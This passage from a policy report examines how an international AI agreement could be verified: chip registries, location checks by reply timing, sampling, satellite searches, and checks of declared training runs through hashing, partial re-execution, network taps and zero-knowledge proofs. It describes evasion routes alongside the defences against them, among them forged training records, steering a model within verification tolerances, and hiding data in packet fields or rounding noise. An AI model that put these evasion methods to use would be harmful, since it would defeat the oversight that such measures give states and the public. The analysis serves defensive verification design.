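| Energy monitoring | None | Unexplained electricity use | Masked use, or a site at a power plant |
| Customs data | None | Unusual imports of chips or parts | Home-made or older chips |
| Financial intelligence | None | Large payments for AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Access to sites | Chips, activity logs, signs of tampering | Hidden hardware, false logs |
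| Chip plant inspections | Access to sites | Number and type of chips | Secret production |
| AI developer inspections | Access to sites | Code, records, staff concerns | Hidden code, work moved to another organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Chip makers | Where each chip is | Altered chips, false locations |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip makers | Forbidden uses | Altered chip software, training spread across many machines |

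States already use the first five methods to check compliance with other kinds of agreement. Wasil and colleagues regard the two that depend on chip makers as promising but long-term.

### How many chips there are

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, gives a detailed public count of AI chips based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100.

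Epoch AI estimates that by this measure the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. More recently the stock has grown 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running summary of its research. If the stock grew at that rate throughout 2026, it is now close to 50 million.

The number of physical chips differs from the number of H100-equivalents, because one new chip can do the work of several H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, the US company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. (The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten cite are probably H100-equivalents too, since the figure matches Epoch AI's total.) The agreement limits computing capacity, so inspectors who count chips have to record each one's model as well as its serial number.

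Outside estimates like these are much too imprecise to verify a treaty, so a verifier needs a record of each chip. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for particular chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. Even a 1 percent error in the world total would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of peak speed, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for one model, in under four hours.

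### Following new chips from the factory

It is easiest to start the record at the fabrication plants. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. They could also sample chips partway through production to check for any agreed security features. If occasional visits left too much doubt, inspectors could stay at the plant permanently, as they did at certain missile facilities under START I, a predecessor of New START.

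Koopmanschap and Barten would then track each chip through testing, packaging and installation. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is a good place to count because no other firm offers the method used for frontier chips at a scale comparable to TSMC's. The verifier can also check the total against sales of high-bandwidth memory, since each model of chip needs a fixed amount. If the three memory makers have sold enough for a million chips and the registry lists 900,000, someone has to explain the difference.

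Each chip gets a unique identifier, and the registry records its owner, its address, and every later sale or move. The United States already requires similar tracking for packages of certain prescription drugs. The US think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed that the government require notice whenever anyone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. An international registry would also cover chips that never leave the country that made them.

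The number of chips a company has received must then equal the number inspectors can find at its sites, plus any it has sold, returned or destroyed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, describes a case where the totals didn't match. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

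#### Chips made in China

A concentrated supply chain helps least with counting the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports to China had paused. Chips made in China would not appear in customs records or TSMC's accounts, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese plants.

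China still has fairly little AI compute. About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, including what China made itself, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Huawei's output is limited mainly by memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 but only 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory plants expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

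But a verifier that lost track of 11 percent of Nvidia's output would still be missing a great many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any plant that the parties cannot track. China would have to accept that rule for the plants it is building to avoid depending on foreign permission. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody can currently build a secret plant for frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex. A hidden plant would be more feasible if less advanced chips became enough to break the agreement, though it would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre of the same period.

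### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

A registry shows where a chip should be. To check this remotely, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result, and the server measures the delay. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

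greatest possible distance (km) = 150 × round-trip time (milliseconds)

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Singapore and the chip answers a server there in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of the server, which rules out a data centre on the Chinese mainland. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. If several servers in different places time the chip's replies, each gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

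The precision depends on how much of the delay is due to distance. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, cables do not run straight, and network equipment and the signing itself take time. Each unexplained millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit. With nearby servers and good connections, the method can place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, and it would not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

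The reply also shows only where the key is. If someone extracts the key from the chip, a small device in Singapore can answer while the chip works elsewhere, so the method relies on tamper-resistant hardware. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot answer, so the agreement needs a rule for missed checks. For example, it could require the owner to present any chip that misses two in a row.

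Many older chips may not support such a system. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. In this case, an inspector can visit the data centre and read the serial number.

### Counting by random sample

No inspectorate can examine millions of chips one by one, but it can test a random sample. Suppose it tests a share p of all chips, and n of them are bad, meaning that someone has tampered with them or removed them. Each bad chip has a probability of 1 − p of escaping the test. The probability that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

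chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors test one chip in 1,000 at random and 1,000 chips are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Three separate rounds raise it to 95 percent, provided the same chips remain bad throughout. For a stock of 20 million chips, each round takes 20,000 tests.

Small violations are much harder to catch. With 100 bad chips, one round at the same rate has less than a 10 percent chance of finding any. To have a 95 percent chance in a single round, inspectors would need to test 3 percent of the stock, or 600,000 chips. With 16 bad chips, the size of cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities, they would need to test 17 percent.

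An inspector can quickly detect missing chips when they make up a large part of one owner's stock. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips. If only 86,000 of them were on site and an inspector had asked to see ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten were there would have been about 1 percent.

The formula assumes that the host cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose, and that a test always detects a bad chip. If a test detects tampering only half the time, the 63 percent chance of detection falls to 39 percent. Inspectors also have to sample individual chips rather than whole buildings. If they visit one building in 1,000 and all the bad chips are in one building, their chance of finding any is 0.1 percent, however many bad chips it holds.

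A large site therefore needs its own sample. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit all of them regularly, but it would need a larger quota than the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed each side.

Inspectors also have to check for the right thing. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes 2,400 chips from an order so large that it required an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but the inspection was meant to make sure that the expensive equipment was installed properly.

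### Chips sold before the agreement

A registry that starts when the agreement takes effect would omit chips already in use. States would have to declare these, and the verifier would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records. Much of the stock should be easy to trace, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

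Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, an outside group, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It has confirmed which buildings hold the chips for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Inspectors with legal powers could ask the owners for the addresses of the remaining chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to find and count because their records are false. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

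Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

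This smuggling happened while the United States was trying to prevent it, which is a serious objection to any plan that relies on controlling sales. An agreement would have some advantages over export controls. Selling the banned chips inside China is now legal, but under an agreement the Chinese government would have promised to help find them. It could also offer an amnesty to owners who declare their chips by a deadline, since many smuggled chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work. None of this would help if the government itself wanted to keep the chips hidden.

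### Searching for hidden sites

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling in proportion to its size. Its cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten compared what would be visible for data centres of three sizes.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
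|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive feature |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would stand out.

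The evidence for a limit of around 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but its sample included only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The computing power that fits under the limit also grows as chips become more efficient. If the next generation does twice as many calculations per watt, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

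Electricity records could reveal a site that satellites miss, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories, and a site of 100 kilowatts would be one among millions of similar commercial customers. The verifier would also need the help of the electricity companies, or spies inside them. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

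All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. A state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or place the chips beside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed its sites, a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

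#### Purchases and people

Investigators can look for a hidden data centre by tracing how its owner obtained the chips. Customs officers can look for a region that imports more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks can report unusually large payments for AI hardware. These checks are most useful while someone is still building up a secret stock. They reveal little about chips that a state set aside years earlier, when buying them was legal.

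People who build or run a secret site may report it. Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging them with anonymous channels, legal protection and rewards. They cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

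The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how the chance of a report rises with the number of people who know about a site. If 100 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With ten people it is below 10 percent. The calculation assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful in a state that can frighten all of them at once or cut off their contact with outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular in-person interviews, so that staff do not have to find a way to reach the verifier.

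Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted communications and their own informants. Several independent methods together are more likely to find a site than any one alone, but a single precaution can defeat more than one of them. For example, a small, remote site gives off less heat, and fewer people know about it.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to derive a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million with no known owner as the rough limit. That limit holds only if every traced chip is where its owner says it is.

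*Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, is more optimistic. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The argument is that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that the governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

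The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. That is less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling into China alone. Both figures can be right only if the two governments find most of the smuggled chips, which depends on China's full cooperation.

In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. If 1.5 percent of the world's stock had escaped the search, 3 million would be missing, so the scenario seems to assume that no single cheat controls most of the missing chips. AI Futures Project expects such a project to progress slowly because it has so little compute compared with everyone else. That is a reason to tolerate some hidden chips, but it applies less well to a low training cap, because half a million H100-equivalents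 could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. A hidden project would still need much longer to produce anything that mattered.

#### Phones, home computers and games consoles

Hardly any of these counts include consumer devices, and no government could register them all. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that governments don't need to. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers working together. Even a government could not enlist that many in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

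The argument is good for an agreement that limits only the very largest models, but weaker if the cap is far below the frontier. For instance, if a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1 percent of that is enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, but they expect better methods of training over slow connections to make a given threshold harder to enforce.

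## How to check declared training runs by repeating parts of them

A registry of chips doesn't show what the chips did. Suppose a company declares that 1,000 of its H100s spent 24 days training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the formula for training compute, this run would take 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit, and 1,000 chips could do it in that time. The company could still have made up these consistent figures to hide a different run.

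Repeating a whole training run to see whether it produces the same model would take as much compute as the original and would expose the company's data, code and weights to the verifier. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repeat only a small, randomly chosen part of the run, on machines that keep this information secret.

### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that later research still draws on. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) Software built into the chips would interrupt the chips' work at random moments and record a fingerprint of the weights in memory. The company would also keep a training transcript of the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Governments would register every chip, so that inspectors could pick some at random, check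 them for tampering and read the fingerprints.

The company would then have to produce a transcript that leads to each fingerprint. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice contains millions of numbers, which a different training history is very unlikely to reproduce. A company that had trained a forbidden model would have to reveal that model's transcript or leave the fingerprint unexplained. The snapshots come at random times because a company that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

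Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, they would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspectors.

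The design left open the large problem of how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. Shavit took the basic test from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues that lets developers prove they trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. A treaty needs an even stronger test, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to forge one than it used for training.

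### Committing to a record, then repeating parts of it

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its training data therefore makes what cryptographers call a commitment. It can keep the data secret but cannot change the data later without being caught.

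For a large dataset, the company builds a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It can later prove that a particular document was in a dataset of two billion by revealing that document and about 31 hashes, while keeping the other documents secret.

The check then goes as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its code and settings, its data in order, and its starting weights.
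2. During training, it regularly saves the weights, with anything else it would need to resume from that point, and publishes a hash of each saved copy.
3. Once the company has published all of these hashes, the verifier picks stretches of the run at random. A stretch is the training between two saved copies.
4. Trusted machines load the weights from the start of a chosen stretch, confirm that they match the published hash, and repeat the training on the committed data.
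5. The machines compare their result with the weights that the company committed for the end of the stretch.

The order matters because a company that knew in advance which stretches would be tested would only need to make those honest. Neither side should control the choice. Each can commit to a secret number by publishing its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to decide which stretches to test.

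Suppose the company in the example divides its run into 10,000 stretches of 200 million tokens, and 1 percent of them are false. A stretch is false if running the committed code on the committed data does not produce the committed weights. By the formula used for sampling chips, 300 random checks find at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time. Repeating 300 stretches takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 3 percent of the original compute. A hundred H100s could do it in about a week.

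If only 0.1 percent of the stretches are false, the verifier has just a 26 percent chance of finding one with 300 checks. Getting back to 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks, which would mean repeating 30 percent of the run. If the company instead saved its weights ten times as often, the run would have 100,000 shorter stretches, and 3,000 checks would again cover only 3 percent of it.

Saving the copies takes a lot of storage. One copy of these weights in 16-bit precision takes 140 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies take 14 petabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a hard-drive price of about €500 for 28 terabytes, so the drives would cost about €250,000. Many training methods also keep running averages for every weight, which can make each saved copy several times larger. Even so, the drives would cost much less than the 1,000 chips, which were worth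 about $30 million at 2025 prices.

### Checking a compute cap

The verifier finds the training run's total computation by adding up the computation in each stretch. Repeating a sample of stretches confirms how much computation each one takes, and the committed record gives the number of stretches. The company cannot leave out stretches from the middle, because each stretch must start with the weights that the previous one ended with.

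A company could still hide the beginning of a run by training a model for months in secret, calling the result its "starting weights", and declaring only the last week. Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from random weights that a publicly known program generates from a short starting number. The verifier runs the program and checks that it gets the same weights. If the company is continuing from an earlier model, the starting weights must instead match the final weights of an earlier verified run, and the verifier adds together the computation used in both runs. Models trained before the agreement may have no usable record, so the verifier would have to estimate the computation used from each model's size and the amount of training data.

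The company also has to keep transcripts of its small runs. Otherwise, inspectors who find a fingerprint on a chip cannot tell whether it came from a brief experiment or a large forbidden run. If the agreement counts failed runs and experiments toward a total, the verifier can sample parts of their transcripts too.

The verifier also learns from repeating a stretch how long the work should have taken. On 1,000 H100s, each stretch in the example takes about three and a half minutes, and the whole run takes 24 days. If the company had declared 48 days for the same run, half the chip time would be unexplained.

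Breaking a compute cap by a wide margin requires hiding a lot of work, so a modest number of checks should catch it. Rules about data are harder to check. If 10 of a run's 10,000 stretches are falsely declared, they hide little compute but contain 2 billion tokens, which may be enough to teach a model something the agreement forbids.

### Checking a data cap

Counting tokens is simple once the company has committed to its data. A program on the trusted machines splits the text into tokens with an agreed method and counts them. If the cap covers only distinct data, the program can find repeated documents by comparing hashes, because identical documents have identical hashes. But a copy with one comma changed has a different hash, so the parties would also need to agree on a test for near-duplicates.

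The program can also look for forbidden content. If one document in 10,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 30,000 documents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does. Searching the whole dataset may also be practical, since searching text takes much less compute than training on it.

This shows what is in the committed data, but the verifier must also know that the model trained on that data and nothing else. Repeating part of the run tests this, because adding, omitting or altering documents would lead to different weights.

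In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need less computation. They named the problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". One of their methods relies on the fact that a model predicts a document unusually well soon after training on it, an effect that then fades. The verifier can take the weights saved at the end of a stretch of training and measure how well they predict the documents that the company says it used in that stretch. If the company used other documents instead, the declared ones will not show this temporary improvement. The test requires only inference, with no repeated training. They also had developers commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, which leaves less freedom to construct a false history afterwards. Their tests caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known at the time.

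More recently, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, got past a memory test of this kind by secretly steering a language model toward chosen wrong answers while it trained on the declared data. The attack succeeded on 86 percent of its targets, the same rate as with no test. They used their own simplified version of the memory test, so the result does not show that every version would fail. But the model had seen the declared documents, and a test that looks only for traces of those documents is unlikely to detect additional steering. Memory tests could still be useful for choosing which stretches of training to repeat.

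In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the company cannot commit to all the data beforehand. It can instead commit to each batch after the model generates it and before training on it. The verifier then has to repeat some of the generation as well, or the company could insert text from elsewhere and declare it as the model's own.

### When an honest repeat gives different numbers

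Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips divide up long sums in different ways, and even one chip may change the order from run to run. In training, each small difference affects all later steps, so the results of two runs gradually diverge even when both follow the declared procedure.

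The final weights will therefore rarely match exactly unless the company takes special care. Proof-of-Learning allowed the original and repeated weights to differ by a small overall distance, but a cheat can hide a deliberate change within that allowance. The weights drift further apart over longer stretches, so these need a larger allowance, which lets a cheat hide a larger change.

#### Comparing gradients

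Su and colleagues' method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the adjustment to each weight. Training programs often limit or scale down these adjustments before applying them, so a change that is obvious in the gradient may be faint in the weights.

OVIG first measures how far honest repeats differ. Several kinds of chip repeat the same short stretches of training, and the calibration program records the spread of the differences, such as the median and the 90th percentile. These values serve as limits, which Su and colleagues tripled in most of the tests as a safety margin. To check a stretch, the verifier repeats it and calculates two gradients on the same batch of data, one from its own final weights and one from the company's. It rejects the stretch if the differences between the gradients exceed the limit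 at any recorded percentile. OVIG checks the whole spread because a single overall distance could miss a large change to a few weights.

Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, using language, image-recognition and image-generation models. They tested four ordinary kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the data. OVIG caught every case, and the differences were typically hundreds of times the limit or more.

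OVIG was also tested against an attacker who knows the limits and steers the model as far as possible without crossing them. This attacker changed 86 percent of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model, when there was no check, but none when OVIG was used. Over stretches of 2,000 training steps, the attack beat the older weight-distance test every time on the same model but still failed against OVIG. Longer stretches also require less storage. In a projected run of a million steps, saving every 2,000th step instead of every step would cut the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

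| Share of the run that the verifier repeats | Extra compute with OVIG, for stretches of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 28.4% |
| 15% | 42.4% |

These costs come from adjusting about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion parameters, a much smaller job than training a frontier model from scratch. Su and colleagues also designed OVIG for a contractor who trains a model for a customer and leaves a deposit. With 5 percent of the run under audit, a contractor who falsifies a single stretch escapes detection 95 percent of the time, and a deposit of about $493 is meant to deter this. A state might be willing to risk far more, so a treaty verifier would have to rely on the probability of detection.

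False alarms also matter more between states. When Su and colleagues reused limits from one setup in another, an average of 0.055 percent of stretches raised false alarms. The worst rate, 1.1 percent, came after a change of dataset. Even at 0.1 percent, 300 checks of an honest run would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. The verifier should therefore repeat a failed stretch, preferably on the same type of chip as the original, before accusing anyone.

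#### Making the numbers match exactly

A company can also set up its software so that every sum happens in a fixed order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The slowdown is much larger for one common way of dividing a model among chips, where the available settings for exactly repeatable results cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. They propose new software for that case.

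Exact repetition is becoming more practical for large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites software that DeepSeek released in April 2026, which gives identical results on every run of its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. If results match exactly, inspectors can compare hashes instead of using a statistical test, and there is no allowance for small differences that a cheater could exploit. But the trusted machines then need the same type of chip as the original run, or software that imitates it exactly. Shavit suggested building one trusted cluster for each type. Since several companies design AI chips, an agreement would need more than one cluster and would have to add more as new generations of chips appeared.

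### Where the repeat takes place

The verifier chooses stretches of training by their hashes, so it does not need to see the data to decide what to test. But somebody still has to load the real weights, data and code into a machine to repeat them. OVIG offers no privacy at this stage, so it cannot be used for secret models without further protection.

Shavit proposes a neutral cluster with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The company brings in the material, and the cluster checks it against the published hashes, repeats the chosen parts of the training run and reports only "passed" or "failed". It can also count and search the data and test the finished model. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together.

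*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes this second arrangement, with a data centre that the parties verify jointly. Because the parties would build it for this purpose, they could examine its parts and control who goes in, which they could not easily do at a company's own data centre while it was serving customers. At the sampling rates in the example, the joint data centre would need about 3 percent of the compute of the runs it checks.

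The hard part is trusting the chips, because a state might suspect that its rival had altered them to leak secrets or approve false results, and nobody can fully inspect a modern processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes separating the powerful machines that repeat the training from much simpler devices that calculate hashes, compare results and control what information leaves the room. Each side needs to secure only the simple devices it relies on. The powerful chips don't have to be trustworthy, as long as they can send information out only through those devices.

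Even the hashes could reveal very short pieces of text, because a verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that one specialised chip could recover any ordinary phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month, assuming the hashed text contained nothing else unpredictable. Hashing longer passages prevents this.

### Tying the record to the chips

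A company could train a forbidden model on its declared chips and also prepare a valid record of a permitted run. The record would pass every repeat test, because its code and data do produce the committed weights. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the declared chips were used for the recorded run.

In Shavit's design, that evidence comes from snapshots the chips take of their own memory. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and a state with unlimited access to a chip might alter it. Network taps avoid these problems. A tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. A large training run constantly sends data between machines because thousands of chips have to combine their gradients after every step.

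Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the verifier install taps on the cables between machines. Each tap hashes the traffic as it passes. If the company's software gives exactly repeatable results, repeating a training step also reproduces the traffic, and its hash must match the one from the tap. To hide a forbidden run, the company would have to make its machines exchange the traffic of the permitted run while they did the forbidden one. However, the taps cannot detect traffic between chips inside the same machine. The researchers also say that the central open engineering problem is working out exactly how the numbers in a calculation appear in the packets on a cable.

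#### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (June 2026) proposes putting the taps on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The taps are meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, but they do not directly stop the chips from doing such work.

The device at the edge first removes places where the company could hide a message. Internet packets carry routine numbers, such as port numbers, that the sender can choose freely, so a company could use them as a code. The device replaces these numbers with random ones that both sides generate by a coin-flip procedure. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could carry a code too. It then hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company stores the contents and later has to show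 that its declared work explains any hash the verifier picks.

Optical splitters, simple glass parts that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of the signals, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. The company can see that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can see that the company has not changed them. A splitter is much easier to inspect than a computer chip with billions of transistors.

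The paper estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips that only answers customers. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, the company would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Grouping more data under each hash and storing it more efficiently could reduce both storage amounts by several orders of magnitude.

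Rounding also causes the largest remaining leak. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences when it repeats a model's answers, the company can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could leak only about one kilobit a day.

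So far this is a design on paper, with a simple software simulation of one part. Its developers expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, since the components already exist. They leave it to others to ensure that the cluster has no hidden radio, power-line signal or other connection that bypasses the device.

### Cryptographic proof instead of repetition

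A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted cluster. It is a file that lets the verifier confirm that a computation on committed inputs gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. The company produces the proof on its own machines, and the verifier checks it on any computer it trusts. The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation.

Proving inference now takes much less computation than it did. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules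 on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve first commits to the model's weights, then makes a separate proof for each answer. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 handled about 110 tokens a second. This took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds.

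The team also wrote a proof that the method is sound and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working program all match, so somebody still has to compare them.

A proof of training has to cover the gradients and the changes to the weights as well as a sequence of answers, over a very large number of steps and thousands of chips, with each step starting from the result of the last. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that earlier proof systems replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with simpler arithmetic that is easier to prove. This may be good enough for inference, but it does not prove that the chips carried out a particular training run. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

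Even if the overhead of proving training were as low as FlashProve's for inference, proving the whole run in the example would take 72 times its original compute. Proving a random 3 percent of the run would take a little over twice the original compute, whereas repeating the same 3 percent on trusted machines would take 3 percent of it. States might accept the extra compute for a few runs if they could not agree on a cluster to trust.

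Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid most of this overhead. In their design, the company publishes hashes of intermediate results as it trains. When the verifier challenges a step, the company repeats it on its own chips and feeds the results to a proof program as private inputs. The program confirms that the results match the published hashes, then checks a random selection of the arithmetic, for example by recalculating single entries in a large table of results. The program works with the chips' real rounding rules and doesn't have to redo the whole step.

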